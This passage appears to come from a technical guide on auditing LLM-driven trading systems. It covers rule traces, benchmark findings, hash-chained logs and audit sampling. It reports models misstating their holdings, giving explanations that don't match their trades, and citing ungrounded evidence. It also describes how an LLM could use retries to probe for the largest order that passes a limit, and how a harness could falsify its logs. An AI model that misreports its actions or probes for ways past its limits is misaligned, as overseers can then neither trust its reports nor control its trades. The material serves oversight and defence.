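| Sound explanation, faulty rule | "The order is worth only $10,000, and the share limit predates the split" | BLOCK, 2,000 shares against 1,500 | No order |

If a trade is permitted but the inputs don't support its stated reason, the rule trace and the fill both look normal. Auditors can find the mismatch only by comparing the explanation with the inputs.

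A reason that cites a superseded rule may do no harm at first. A 9.5% holding, for example, is acceptable under both the old 12% cap and the new cap in version 7. But the LLM's instructions probably still contain the old cap, so the LLM will keep proposing orders that version 7 blocks. Finding the old version's hash in the rule trace would be more serious, because it would mean the server itself was out of date.

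A faulty rule can look like a false claim of compliance, since in both cases the LLM's explanation supports the order and the code blocks it. Telling them apart requires knowing the rule's purpose, which code can't determine. A fund that treats every BLOCK as proof of an LLM error will therefore never discover that a rule is too strict. A rule that is too loose is harder to notice, because the order goes through. One sign might be an explanation that mentions a 12% holding when the trace records ALLOW.

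The rule trace and the trade can also conflict directly. The most urgent disagreement is when the broker reports a fill for an order that the rules blocked or that has no rule trace, because orders are then reaching the market without passing the checks.

Auditors may also need to investigate why a system didn't trade. *CLQT* (2026), a benchmark for LLMs that manage portfolios, describes two models that held their positions on the same day without deciding to. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a complete investment thesis but ran out of tool calls before it committed to an allocation. MiniMax M3 left a required list empty, so the system rejected its output and held by default. In both cases, the account would look the same as if the model had chosen to hold. The log therefore needs separate entries for "decided to hold" and "failed to decide".

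### Obeying the rules and accounting for them

An LLM can keep to its rules without giving any sign that it checked them. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LIVEMACE*, scored the two abilities separately. Five LLMs traded simulated money at live prices for 30 days from 13 April 2026. Every four hours, each could trade six cryptocurrencies and 17 US stocks. In the part of the study about rules, the LLMs received them as text, in three tiers:

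- system limits, such as a maximum of 20% of equity for any single order
- client limits, such as a maximum of 15% of equity in one asset and a minimum of 10% in cash
- client preferences, such as not reversing a trade within 60 minutes

The LLMs had to put higher tiers first, list every rule they checked, and explain how they resolved any conflicts. A program then checked what they had done. The score for obeying rules is the share of decision rounds in which the model broke no limit, multiplied by the average share of preferences that its trades satisfied. The other score came from a separate LLM auditor, which rated each written account from 1 to 10 for identifying the right rules and from 1 to 10 for handling conflicts. This score is the sum of the two ratings divided by 20.

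| Model | Return | Rounds with no limit broken | Obeying rules | Accounting for rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.5% | 88.8% | 0.872 | 0.882 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.8% | 87.7% | 0.847 | 0.623 |
| Grok-4.20 | 3.1% | 83.4% | 0.751 | 0.775 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 68.2% | 0.634 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3-Max | 4.4% | 61.3% | 0.612 | 0.511 |

Gemini and DeepSeek obeyed the rules about equally well, but DeepSeek's explanations were much worse. DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 earned almost the same return, but GPT-5.4 broke a limit in about 32% of its rounds, compared with 12% for DeepSeek. For GPT-5.4, that was about two rounds a day. A client who saw only the returns would have had no reason to prefer either model.

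The gap between Gemini's and DeepSeek's accounts depends partly on the auditor. It was 0.26 with the main auditor, but 0.10 and 0.13 when two other LLMs marked the same records. The bottom of the ranking was more stable, with DeepSeek fourth and Qwen3-Max last under all three auditors.

### Errors in working out the holding

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max broke the 15% cap on a single asset more often than any other limit, at 31 and 36 times per 100 decisions. They generally did so by miscalculating the holding, as the fund's model did, rather than by overlooking the cap.

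On 5 May, GPT-5.4 wrote that the cryptocurrency SOL made up about 13.66% of its account and that buying another $600 would keep the holding below 15%. The account was worth a little over $10,000, so $600 was almost 6% of it, and the checker calculated that the trade brought the holding to 19.44%. Two hours later, a $900 order raised the holding to 28.04%.

Qwen3-Max treated the 15% cap as a target. On 13 April it put exactly $1,500 of its $10,000 into the cryptocurrency ETH. A price rise of about 5% then took the position to 15.69%. In its explanation, Qwen3-Max correctly attributed the excess to the price rise and identified a gap in the policy, which had no rule for this case. It cut ETH back to exactly 15%, then requested $1,512 of SOL as a 15% position, although it already held $1,284 of SOL. The checker calculated a combined SOL holding of 27.74%. Zhao and colleagues found no matching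 order or fill in the account's ledger, so the breach never went beyond the request.

One fix is to have code calculate the trade size. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark for LLMs that trade stocks, an order can specify a target weight instead of a number of shares. If Qwen3-Max had specified a target weight of 15% in SOL, code would have subtracted the existing holding and bought only about $228 more. The benchmark also rejects orders that break position limits, logs each rejection and processes the rest of the decision. The fund would need both measures, because an LLM can also set a target weight above the cap.

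### Four kinds of account

The other examples from *LIVEMACE* all come from DeepSeek-V3.2. They show why an auditor can't infer compliance from the quality of an explanation, or the reverse.

On 2 May DeepSeek made four small trades and broke no limit, but its 30 turns of reasoning and tool calls didn't mention any rules. The auditor gave it 0.1, the lowest possible score. Of DeepSeek's 163 rounds, 14 contained no rule citation.

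In its explanation on 19 April, DeepSeek cited the right rules in the right order of priority but used the wrong figures for its own holdings. It reported that ETH and SOL had reached 15.10% and 15.43%, and sold a little of each to get back under 15%, although the checker found no breach.

A real breach occurred on 1 May, when cash had fallen to 9.92%, below the 10% minimum, and ETH stood at 15.06%. DeepSeek identified both problems and fixed them with one $60 sale. The auditor gave its explanation full marks, but the checker counted the round as a failure because the portfolio was in breach when the round began. A manager who looked only at the number of breaches would have marked DeepSeek down for the round in which it handled the rules best.

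The auditor also made mistakes. For 19 April, it reported that DeepSeek had fabricated the repair trades, but Zhao and colleagues confirmed that the trades were in the ledger. The checker's results are also questionable. One preference discourages trades below 10% of equity, but its list of exceptions refers to a "1% threshold". All four trades on 2 May were well below 10%, yet the checker recorded the preferences as fully satisfied, so its code seems to differ from the written rule. The auditor was given the checker's results as the correct answers, so it could not challenge them.

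The study covers a single month, and each model's rule-following scores come from one continuous run, so the models might have ranked differently in another month. The study's score for explanations measures whether a model wrote about the right rules, not whether those rules influenced its decision.

### Checking reports against the account

Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AStockArena*, had 13 LLMs trade ten Shanghai stocks with simulated money from March to June 2026. Each LLM made three decisions a day for 82 days, which gave 3,198 decisions in all. To establish what a model had really done, the researchers began with its account:

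net trade = shares held after the decision − shares held before it

They worked out how much the fund had traded from the change in its holdings. If the fund held 1,400 shares of X before a decision and 1,700 after it, it bought 300, whatever the model reported. They checked this figure against the fills, then compared it with the quantities in the model's report, its trade requests and the trading system's responses.

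A real fund would also need to record each fill, because buying 300 shares and selling 300 between two snapshots gives a net trade of zero. It would need to adjust for share splits too, since they change a holding without any trade. If X split each share into ten, the unadjusted formula would show a purchase of 12,600 shares.

Liu and colleagues applied eight checks. Code handled the four on execution, and people judged the rest. The last column gives the range across the 12 models that traded, as a share of the decisions in which they did so:

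| Area | What the check asks | Decisions with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Is there a valid report? | 0–13% |
| Execution | Does the report match the account? | 0–25% |
| Execution | Do the trade requests match the account? | 0–23% |
| Execution | Do the system's responses match the account? | 0–18% |
| Evidence | Are the cited facts real, undistorted and consistent with the trade? | 14–57% |
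| Evidence | Does the report deal with the key facts available at the time? | 39–63% |
| Account | Are statements about holdings, costs, profits and cash correct? | 0–49% |
| Account | Does the report explain how this trade follows from the last one in the same stock? | 0–23% |

A "gap" is either a confirmed failure or a case that nobody could verify from the records. Of the 1,070 decisions with trades that the researchers annotated, 781 (72.99%) had at least one gap. In 30 of those, the only gaps were unverifiable cases. The other 751, about 70% of the 1,070, had at least one confirmed failure.

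Evidence was the main weakness, with gaps in two-thirds of these decisions. Typically, a model's report justified a purchase by citing a company's growing revenue but omitted a large loss reported in the same material. To avoid hindsight bias, the annotators listed the key facts before seeing the model's report, the direction of the trade or later prices. A model could trade despite an unfavourable fact and still pass if its report explained why.

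Execution gaps were rarer, but some models had many. Qwen3 235B always filed a valid report, yet the report didn't match the account in 25% of its 40 trading decisions. A fund that only checks whether a report exists would have missed these mismatches.

A model can also have a low error rate because it makes few checkable statements. DeepSeek V3.1 made no errors about its account, but only 12 of its 51 trades came with a checkable statement. Claude Haiku 4.5 made checkable statements for 97% of its trades and got many of them wrong. If the fund scores only errors, it will favour models that leave their holdings out of their explanations, so it should require a statement of the holding with every order.

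Newer models seem to keep better records but still omit facts. Liu and colleagues later ran GPT-6 Sol on the same historical data. None of its 96 trades had gaps in execution or in statements about its account, but 41 had gaps in evidence.

### How far to trust the annotations

Two of the study's authors independently labelled the evidence and account checks, and agreed about 96% of the time on average. Two outside practitioners joined them only to settle disagreements, so any assumption the two authors shared would have gone uncorrected.

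Raw agreement can also flatter annotators when nearly every case has the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators agreed on 94.43% of cases when checking successive trades. But they labelled almost everything "coherent", so chance would have produced 89.08% agreement, and kappa was only 0.49. One annotator found 15 "partially coherent" cases and the other found 77, with 10 in common. Kappa was much higher for the two evidence checks, at about 0.90 and 0.95, so the study's main finding has a firmer basis than its results on successive trades.

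### Did the flagged trades lose money?

Liu and colleagues also replayed each account without the trades flagged for evidence gaps, and the average return rose by 8.86 percentage points. As a control, they removed the same numbers of purchases and sales at random. This raised returns by 5.32 points on average, and 95% of the random runs fell between −0.08 and 11.26 points. The gain from removing the flagged trades is within that range, so it may not mean that poorly supported trades are bad trades.

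Most of the removed trades were sales, 563 out of 849, so the replay largely tested what would have happened if the models had kept their shares longer. For GPT-6 Sol, removing 41 flagged trades raised the return from 4.85% to 38.28%. But 28 of the 41 were sales, and removing them prevented 22 later orders from going through. The account's largest fall from a peak also grew, from 8.2% to 15.0%. The audit is still useful for finding decisions that nobody can justify, but it doesn't show that a fund would make more money by blocking them.

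Unlike a real market, the simulation also filled every accepted order immediately, in full and at the current price, so it couldn't produce the partial fills and delays that cause many mismatches between reports and trades. Each model had only one run, on ten stocks in one period.

### Which record prevails

When two records disagree, the fund needs to have decided beforehand which one it will act on. No single record is best for every question:

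| Question | Record to act on | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| How many shares did the fund trade? | The fills confirmed by the broker or exchange | The change in the holdings at the broker |
| Did the rules allow the order? | The approved version in force at the time, run on the recorded inputs | The rule trace |
| Is the rule itself right? | The written policy, as the head of risk interprets it | The reviewed test cases |
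| Why did the LLM propose the order? | None | The inputs, and reruns with one input changed |

The system's own record of an order shouldn't outrank the broker's, since it can show a fill that hasn't happened yet, as AllPath's did.

The rule trace normally settles whether the rules allowed an order, but only if its hash matches an approved version. If a server ran the wrong version, the trace is good evidence of what the server did but not of what the fund permitted.

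An LLM's explanation does not override any of these records. The explanation may still be right, as in the case of the share split, and then a person should change the rule. The order stays blocked until they do, because otherwise a persuasive explanation would be enough to get an order past any limit.

### What to do with the order

Most disagreements that appear before an order goes out have a fairly simple answer.

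If an order breaches the rules in force, the system should block it, send the LLM the rule trace and let it try again. The fund should limit the number of attempts, perhaps to two, because an LLM with unlimited attempts can use trial and error to find the largest order that passes. The log has to keep every attempt, including the first explanation.

**Reducing** the order is acceptable only if a version of the rule set provides for it, and the fund's position limit does not. The explanation will still describe the original quantity, so code should add a note giving both quantities and the rule that caused the reduction.

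The system should defer the order if more data could soon settle the disagreement. For example, if the fund's records show 1,400 shares of X and the broker's show 1,500, the system should query the broker again before buying more.

The system should **escalate** a disagreement to a person if code can't settle it. This includes claims that a rule is faulty and large orders with ungrounded reasons. If an order is small and within every limit, sending it and flagging the explanation for review is probably enough. Asking the LLM for a better reason is risky, because it may invent one that passes the checks.

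If the explanation cites a superseded rule, the result under the current version determines what happens to the order, and someone corrects the LLM's instructions afterwards.

The fund can't block a trade that has already happened, so it has to limit the consequences. Suppose the fund buys 600 shares of X but records only 400 of them. The next limit check would then allow it to buy another 200, taking the real holding to 2,200 shares, or 11% of equity. The fund should therefore stop buying X until its records match the broker's. If the broker reports a fill that no rule trace shows was allowed, the fund should stop all purchases, since the fault may affect every stock.

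### Leaving the way out open

These responses suit purchases better than sales. Suppose the fund holds 2,000 shares of X, bad news arrives, and the LLM proposes selling 1,000 because "the fund holds 2,400 shares, above its limit". Both the share count and the claimed breach are wrong. But the sale would still halve the fund's exposure to X, and blocking it because of its explanation would leave the fund fully exposed while the price fell.

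Blocking trades with evidence gaps could often stop a fund from selling. In *AStockArena*, two-thirds of these trades were sales, so a fund that blocked them all would have blocked hundreds of exits. That would have helped in the months that Liu and colleagues studied, but it could be disastrous in a crash.

Limits can also prevent a fund from correcting a problem. When an account in *LIVEMACE* lost more than 5% in a day, one system limit cancelled all open orders and suspended the LLM's permission to trade for the rest of the session. This stops the LLM from making things worse, but as written it also stops it from selling whatever is causing the loss. Banning only purchases would avoid this. Similarly, a rule that froze trading whenever an account was in breach would have prevented DeepSeek's $60 repair on 1 May.

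The fund can let a sale go ahead despite a faulty explanation if code confirms that:

1. The fund holds the shares, after subtracting those in unfilled sell orders, so the sale can't create a short position.
2. The limit price is close to the market, perhaps within 3% of the last trade.
3. The holding doesn't offset the risk of another position. If it does, selling it could increase the fund's total risk.
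4. The day's sales stay below a total that the head of risk has set, so that a malfunctioning LLM can't sell the whole portfolio.

A sale that fails any of these goes immediately to a person who has a short deadline and a named deputy. The system flags the explanation either way, and someone reviews it after the sale.

An important exception is when the explanation or the inputs suggest that the LLM is selling because of inside information. The sale should then wait for a person, even if the fund loses money in the meantime, because lowering the fund's risk doesn't make such a trade acceptable.

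### How many alarms are real

Every check on explanations will sometimes raise a false alarm. Suppose the fund makes 1,000 decisions and 2% of them contain a real disagreement. Its check detects 95% of the real ones, and wrongly flags 5% of the decisions that have nothing wrong with them:

```
Real disagreements     1,000 × 2%   =  20
Detected                  20 × 95%  =  19
False alarms             980 × 5%   =  49
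All alarms                19 + 49   =  68
Share that are real       19 ÷ 68   =  28%
```

Only 19 of the 68 alarms are real, although the check sounds accurate. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take over 11 hours, about eight of them spent on decisions with nothing wrong. A reviewer who finds that most alarms are false may start to dismiss them all.

Catching more of the real disagreements would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. If the check caught all 20, the fund would have 69 alarms, and 49 would still be false. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would leave about 29 alarms, 19 of them real.

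The fund's model should give the action, quantity, resulting holding and rule set version in separate fields, so that code can compare them exactly with the rule trace and the fill. Extracting decisions from free text can create false disagreements. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared what LLM agents said they would do with what they did. When a program searched their free text for the decision, it found mismatches in 26.4% of cases for Claude Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini Flash-Lite. The rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8% when the agents had to put the decision in a marked field. Most of the apparent mismatches were search errors, often because the program picked an option the agent had mentioned but rejected.

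Timing also causes false alarms. An explanation that lists 500 shares will differ from the broker's record while the order is only partly filled, so the final comparison should come after the order is filled, cancelled or expired.

The fund could also pass each alarm to a second check. If that check were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first check's, about 18 real alarms and 2 or 3 false ones would remain. The errors of two LLMs probably wouldn't be fully independent, because both may well misread the same ambiguous sentence in the same way. Independent errors are more plausible when the second check is code that compares numbers.

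The result also depends heavily on how common real disagreements are. If 70% of decisions had one, roughly the rate of confirmed failures in *AStockArena*, the same check would raise 680 alarms, of which 665 would be real. That would be too many for the fund to review one by one, and it would do better to correct the LLM's instructions or replace the model. Evidence gaps may be common enough to call for such a fix, but a fill without permission should be very rare.

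The fund should therefore give each kind of alarm its own response. An alarm about a fill that no rule allowed should interrupt someone at once, even if some of these alarms are false. An alarm about an ungrounded reason for a small permitted purchase can wait for a daily review. If every alarm held up its order, then of every 1,000 decisions the fund would delay 49 sound ones to catch 19 bad ones, and some of the delayed orders would be sales.

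## Recording a decision so that it can be reconstructed

All of these checks compare records, so they fail if a record is missing or if nobody can tell which explanation belongs to which fill. A decision trace should therefore hold:

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Prices, news and other data, with the time each item arrived | What did the system know at that moment? |
| The full prompt, including standing instructions | What did the fund ask the model to do? |
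| Model identifier and settings | Which model answered, and how was it set up? |
| Tool calls and their results | What did the model look up or attempt? |
| Raw output | What did the model propose, and what reason did it give? |
| Rule set version and its hash | Which rules did this server apply? |
| Rule trace | What did each rule decide, and from which numbers? |
| Human approvals | Who approved exactly what, and what did they see? |
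| Order identifier | Which of the broker's records belong to this decision? |
| Broker's response | Did the broker accept the order? |
| Fills | How much did the fund trade, and at what price? |
| Account before and after | What did the trade change? |

A general model name may not identify which model produced an output, because the provider can move that name to a newer model. For the commercial models in TradeArena, Xue therefore records the exact name the provider uses, the platform that carried the request and the date of access.

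An approval must be tied to one exact order. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a recording system that had passed its own audit even though it could count a person's approval of 100 as approval of 1,000,000. The system linked the approval to an attempt, and the proposal within that attempt could change. Including a hash of the order in the approval ties the two together, though Arslan found five ways around his first fix. The trace should also record what the approver saw. *AllPath* stores each waiting order with the price that triggered it, the text of the rule and the intent behind it.

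A blank field is ambiguous. An empty approval field could mean that the order didn't need approval or that the system lost the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that logs may need explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. For approvals, the fund can write "not required" when an order doesn't need one.

### The fund's trace

Suppose that after the block, the model proposed buying 500 shares of X, and the broker filled the order in two parts. Every entry below carries the same decision identifier, D-0412:

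| Entry | Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:52 | Inputs: X at $50.00, 1,400 shares held, equity $1,000,000, two news stories; prompt, model and settings | Harness |
| 2 | 14:03:00 | Proposed: buy 1,000, "the order is 5% of equity, within the 10% limit" | Model |
| 3 | 14:03:01 | Checked: version 7, 12% against 10%, BLOCK | Rule code |
| 4 | 14:03:19 | Proposed: buy 500, with a new explanation | Model |
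| 5 | 14:03:20 | Checked: version 7, 9.5% against 10%, ALLOW; approval not required | Rule code |
| 6 | 14:03:20 | Submitted: order D-0412-2, 500 shares at up to $50.00 | Harness |
| 7 | 14:03:21 | Accepted | Broker |
| 8 | 14:03:24 | Filled: 300 at $50.00 | Broker |
| 9 | 14:05:41 | Filled: 200 at $50.00 | Broker |
| 10 | 14:05:42 | Account: 1,900 shares of X, worth $95,000 | Broker |

A single row with the status "bought 500" would hide the blocked attempt and the two minutes in which the fund held only 300 of the shares. Separate entries for proposing, submitting and filling an order also prevent AllPath's mistake of showing a submission as a fill.

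The harness writes entry 6 before it sends the order. If it sent the order first and then crashed, the broker would have an order that the fund's records lacked. After restarting, the system might send a second order for 500 shares, which the position limit would allow because it wouldn't count the first. With entry 6 in place, the restarted system can find the submission without a response and query the broker about it. Under this principle, which Arslan calls "evidence before effect", the system releases an action only once the record of the decision is safely in storage.

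### Recording now or rebuilding later

A fund could save less data and reconstruct the rest when someone asks. Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Inside the Trading Loop* that this can go badly. They designed a trading system with two LLM analysts, but its simulated-money account ran on fixed fallback rules from March to August 2026. To estimate how the system would have traded with the LLMs, they had to rebuild its inputs.

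The original reconstruction of the account used headlines from another supplier, which might have been revised since, because the original headlines hadn't been archived. Most of the LLMs' responses were collected after the dates it covered. The simulation filled orders at opening prices but used some inputs from later in the day, so it could trade on information that wasn't yet available. Over the same dates, the reconstruction returned 25.8 percentage points more than the recorded account, partly because the account had a period without fills and kept some leftover holdings. An auditor who had only the reconstruction would have greatly overestimated the account's return.

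Recording events as they happen slows the system slightly. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a layer that intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a signed record. An LLM typically takes at least a second to respond, so the fund would not notice the delay.

### Full text or references

Thousands of decisions may share the same standing instructions, and many may use the same news story, so the fund can store each such item once and put its hash in every trace that uses it. A web link isn't an adequate reference, because the publisher can edit or remove the page. The full prompt is worth keeping exactly as the model received it, because the code that assembles prompts also changes.

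References help only if an auditor can follow them. *Reliable Before Profitable* tested this on 44 records from the development of trading strategies. An LLM had to find specific pieces of evidence in each record with a fixed number of lookups. It found all of them when the files were linked and ordered by stage, 43.2% when it had the same files without that organisation, and 27.6% when it had only the final files. All 44 decisions could be rerun from the organised records, but none could be rerun from the other two sets. The test used the developers' own system and counted a rerun only if every part matched, so the other records may still be useful, but saving files in a folder is not enough to produce a decision trace.

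### Identifiers and clocks

The entries in a trace come from several systems, which need a common identifier. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) describes an invented case in which an agent needs a person's approval for each email it sends. One email has the same identifier in the agent's log, the approval server's records and the mail gateway's records. The recipient and attachment match in all three, so an auditor can conclude that the email complied. For another email, the agent's log has no identifier and the approval server has lost an hour of records. Nobody can tell whether that email complied, and Zhao argues that reporting a violation would be an error.

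If the broker accepts client references, the fund can send its identifier D-0412-2 with the order and save the broker's own number beside it. Otherwise an auditor would have to match orders by time and size, which doesn't work if the fund sends two orders for 500 shares in the same second.

Times from different machines can also mislead. If the fund's clock were five seconds fast, its log would show the order being submitted at 14:03:25, one second after the first fill in the broker's log. The fund should synchronise its clocks to a common source and log how far each one has drifted. Some trading firms also have legal limits on drift. Within a single log, numbering the entries with a counter is a more reliable way to record their order than using a clock, because entry 6 comes after entry 5 whatever the times show.

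Even a counter shows only the order in which entries reached the log. If the model requests a price and a news story together, the price may arrive first without having influenced the request for news. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) therefore tags actions that ran at the same time.

### Matching the detail to the stakes

Not every use of an LLM needs a trace this detailed. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, sets out four tiers of logging. The examples in the last column apply them to the fund:

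| Tier | What the system logs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Security events such as failed logins | An assistant that drafts code for people to review |
| 1 | Data, prompts, tool calls, times and final decisions | Trying out a strategy with simulated money |
| 2 | Tier 1, plus reasoning that the model writes before each tool call | Market summaries for clients |
| 3 | Tier 2, plus full context, tamper-evident storage and live monitoring | Orders that no person approves |

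In every tier, including Tier 0, the organisation has to write down its risk analysis and explain why it chose that level.

Some providers hide the model's internal reasoning. According to FINOS, an organisation that uses such a model can't fully reach Tier 3 and should document the limitation. It can still ask the model to write reasons before calling a tool, but these may omit what the hidden reasoning contained. The trace should mark the reasoning field "withheld by provider" and include the reasoning setting and any summary the provider returns. The missing reasoning makes it harder to establish why the model proposed a trade, but no harder to check whether the rules allowed it.

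Bindschaedler and colleagues go further and deliberately leave out internal reasoning. They argue that it varies between models and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that the provider's contract may prohibit logging it. For a trading system, leaving it out seems too strict where the contract permits logging, because the fund would lose any admission in the reasoning like GPT-4's about the merger tip.

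Only the top tier includes tamper evidence, although it is one of the parts that add the least overhead. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full recorder adds about 48 millionths of a second per event. Generating extra reasoning adds far more overhead and gives weaker evidence, so a fund at Tier 1 could reasonably add tamper evidence before reasoning.

### Making changes visible

An append-only log relies on software to block changes to old entries, but an administrator may be able to bypass that software. Tamper evidence lets someone else detect such changes but doesn't prevent them.

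The first step is to hash each entry. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A toy version is easier to follow. Suppose the hash of an entry is the remainder after dividing this sum by 97:

```
7 × (previous entry's hash) + (number in this entry)
```

The second step is already in the formula. Because each hash includes the previous one, the entries form a chain. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash. Here is a chain of three entries based on the fund's trace, before and after someone changes the second from 1,000 shares to 600 to hide the attempted breach:

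| Entry | Original number | Original hash | Number after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shares held | 1,400 | 42 | 1,400 | 42 |
| 2. First proposal | 1,000 | 33 | 600 | 21 |
| 3. Second proposal | 500 | 52 | 500 | 65 |

For the second entry, the original sum is 7 × 42 + 1,000 = 1,294, which leaves a remainder of 33. If a forger changes the 1,000 shares to 600, the sum becomes 894 and the remainder becomes 21. If the log still shows 33, the auditor finds the mismatch at entry 2. If the forger also replaces 33 with 21, the auditor finds the mismatch at entry 3, because its hash of 52 was computed from 33.

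*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for authorising agents' actions that includes a checker that works this way. The checker recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first break, distinguishing a missing entry number from a wrong link or altered contents.

But a forger who controls the whole log can recalculate every later hash too. The chain is then consistent but ends in 65 instead of 52. Only someone who saved the original 52 can detect the change, so the fund has to give its latest hash to an outsider.

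A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one entry without receiving the whole log. With eight entries, the fund hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four, then two, then a single "root". To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the fund gives the auditor that entry and three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines them and compares the result with the root. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof.

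In the last step, the fund sends the root to an outside timestamping service, which signs it together with the time. The service never sees the trades, but the fund can no longer replace the log from before that time without detection. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log run by the same organisation as the agent still requires outsiders to trust that organisation.

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a public blockchain, which costs $2.30 per 100,000 events. They consider this worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on a neutral intermediary. A timestamping service can be simpler for a fund and an auditor who both trust it. With either method, the interval between roots limits the protection. If the fund sends roots at 14:00 and 14:10, someone who takes over the system at 14:06 can still rewrite the whole of D-0412.

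### What an intact log leaves open

A hash chain can pass verification even if its entries are false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the coding agent aider and then made its harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

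Errors can also enter a record by accident. Arslan's lending system judged each loan by the amount the LLM extracted from the application. In two sets of test runs, it paid out four and three loans, respectively, for which the extracted amount was lower than the amount requested. The record of each decision was intact, but the decision was based on a wrong number. The fund's log would similarly preserve a wrong share price, so an auditor should compare important inputs with their original source.

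Omissions are harder to find because nothing in the log points to them. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, another coding agent, as released. In 19 of 28 runs, its log lacked tool calls the model had made, because the harness had rejected the model's reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. A trading harness with this fault could reject a model's proposal to breach a limit and keep no record of it.

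Careful reading does not reliably detect altered records. Dai and colleagues tested readers on unaltered records and on records with one altered item. The best of three LLM readers flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones, while a human panel flagged 37% and 10%, respectively. Comparing each record with a second one kept outside the harness worked much better. In one set of runs, with all the rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

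Zhao proves a similar result. If the audited party can leave actions out of its own records, those records alone can never establish that every action complied, although a single confirmed violation would disprove it.

The broker already keeps its own record of the fund's orders and fills. Comparing it with the fund's log in both directions reveals orders that the fund failed to log and fills that it made up. The broker never sees blocked proposals, so for those the fund needs a separate record of what passes between the harness and the model. In Dai and colleagues' test, the model provider's stored copy of every call matched their outside record byte for byte, so a provider's records could serve this purpose where customers can obtain them.

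### The costs of keeping it all

Storage is rarely the main burden. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder uses 512 bytes per event, not counting the full contents. A system that made 480 decisions a day, with ten events each, would add about 2.5 MB a day, or 0.9 GB a year. Storing another 50 KB of unique text per decision would add almost 9 GB a year. Checking the chain is quick. Arslan's verifier took 254.5 seconds to check 100 million events.

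Keeping the records confidential is more difficult. Prompts, rules and rejected trades could reveal the fund's strategy to a competitor, or to an employee about to join one. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event's contents with a different key and store them separately from the chain. The fund could give an auditor only the keys to the ten entries of D-0412. But a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read every event in it.

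A hash doesn't always hide the data it was computed from. Someone who knew that an entry contained only an order size could hash every number from 1 to 10,000 and look for a match. Adding a long random number to the entry before hashing prevents this, as long as the random number stays secret.

Traces may also contain personal data, such as the names of clients and approvers. Deleting an entry would break the chain, but keeping it might violate a duty to erase the data. *aiAuthZ* removes the encrypted contents once the retention period ends and logs the removal. It keeps the hashes and the outcome of each decision, so the chain still passes its check. The part that remains must not contain names, and an auditor can no longer read the deleted contents. The fund should therefore stop scheduled deletion for any decision under dispute and, before any deletion, check whether the law requires it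 to keep the record longer.

A complete log is of little use if nobody reads it, as with Knight Capital's warning e-mails. Logs are easier to search when they store information in separate fields. In synthetic tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, searching by field for the results of policy checks returned only relevant events, while just 1.3% of plain text search results were relevant.

Code can also do most of the routine reading. At the end of each day, it can check that every proposal ended in a block, a cancellation, an expiry or a fill, that every submission has a response, and that every fill at the broker has a rule trace. Any record that fails a check should go to a named person the same evening, while the broker and the staff involved can still easily find out what happened.

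## Sampling and replaying past decisions

Daily checks can confirm that every record has its counterpart, but someone still has to examine individual decisions and establish whether the fund permitted them. An outside auditor can rarely examine them all, and samples them instead. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the auditors of US listed companies, and PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines sampling as applying an audit procedure to less than 100% of the items in an account balance or class of transactions in order to evaluate some characteristic of it. For a trading system, the auditor can:

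1. Define the population of decisions.
2. Draw a random sample, then add every large, blocked or overridden case.
3. Reconstruct each selected decision from its trace and the broker's records.
4. Replay it.
5. Classify the result.
6. Report the failures, along with how many more the sample could have missed.

### Defining the population

A list of trades is the wrong population to sample from, because it leaves out blocked orders, failed runs and decisions to hold. For example, if a model should have sold an asset but did nothing, the mistake won't appear in the list.

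A better sampling unit is one run of the system, with everything that followed from it. D-0412 then counts once, including both its blocked order for 1,000 shares and its purchase of 500. Counting fills would include D-0412 twice and omit any decision to hold.

The auditor also has to check that the population is complete. Suppose the fund's system runs every two minutes of the 6.5-hour US trading day. That makes 195 decisions a day, or 12,090 in a quarter with 62 trading days. If the log contains only 11,900, the fund has to account for the other 190 before the auditor draws a sample, since the missing runs may be the ones that went wrong. Orders at the broker that have no decision trace go on a separate list, and the auditor examines all of them.

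### Drawing the sample

FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* (2023), from the UK's Financial Reporting Council, warns that different approaches can produce samples that differ significantly in size, composition and how well they represent the population. With a random sample, the auditor can calculate how many failures it might have missed. If a share p of all decisions are failures, this is the calculation for a sample of n that contains none:

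```
Chance of drawing no failures     (1 − p)^n
Set that chance to 5%             (1 − p)^n = 0.05
Upper bound for n = 150           p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) = 1.98%
Sample needed for p = 0.5%        n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.995) = 597.6, so 598
```

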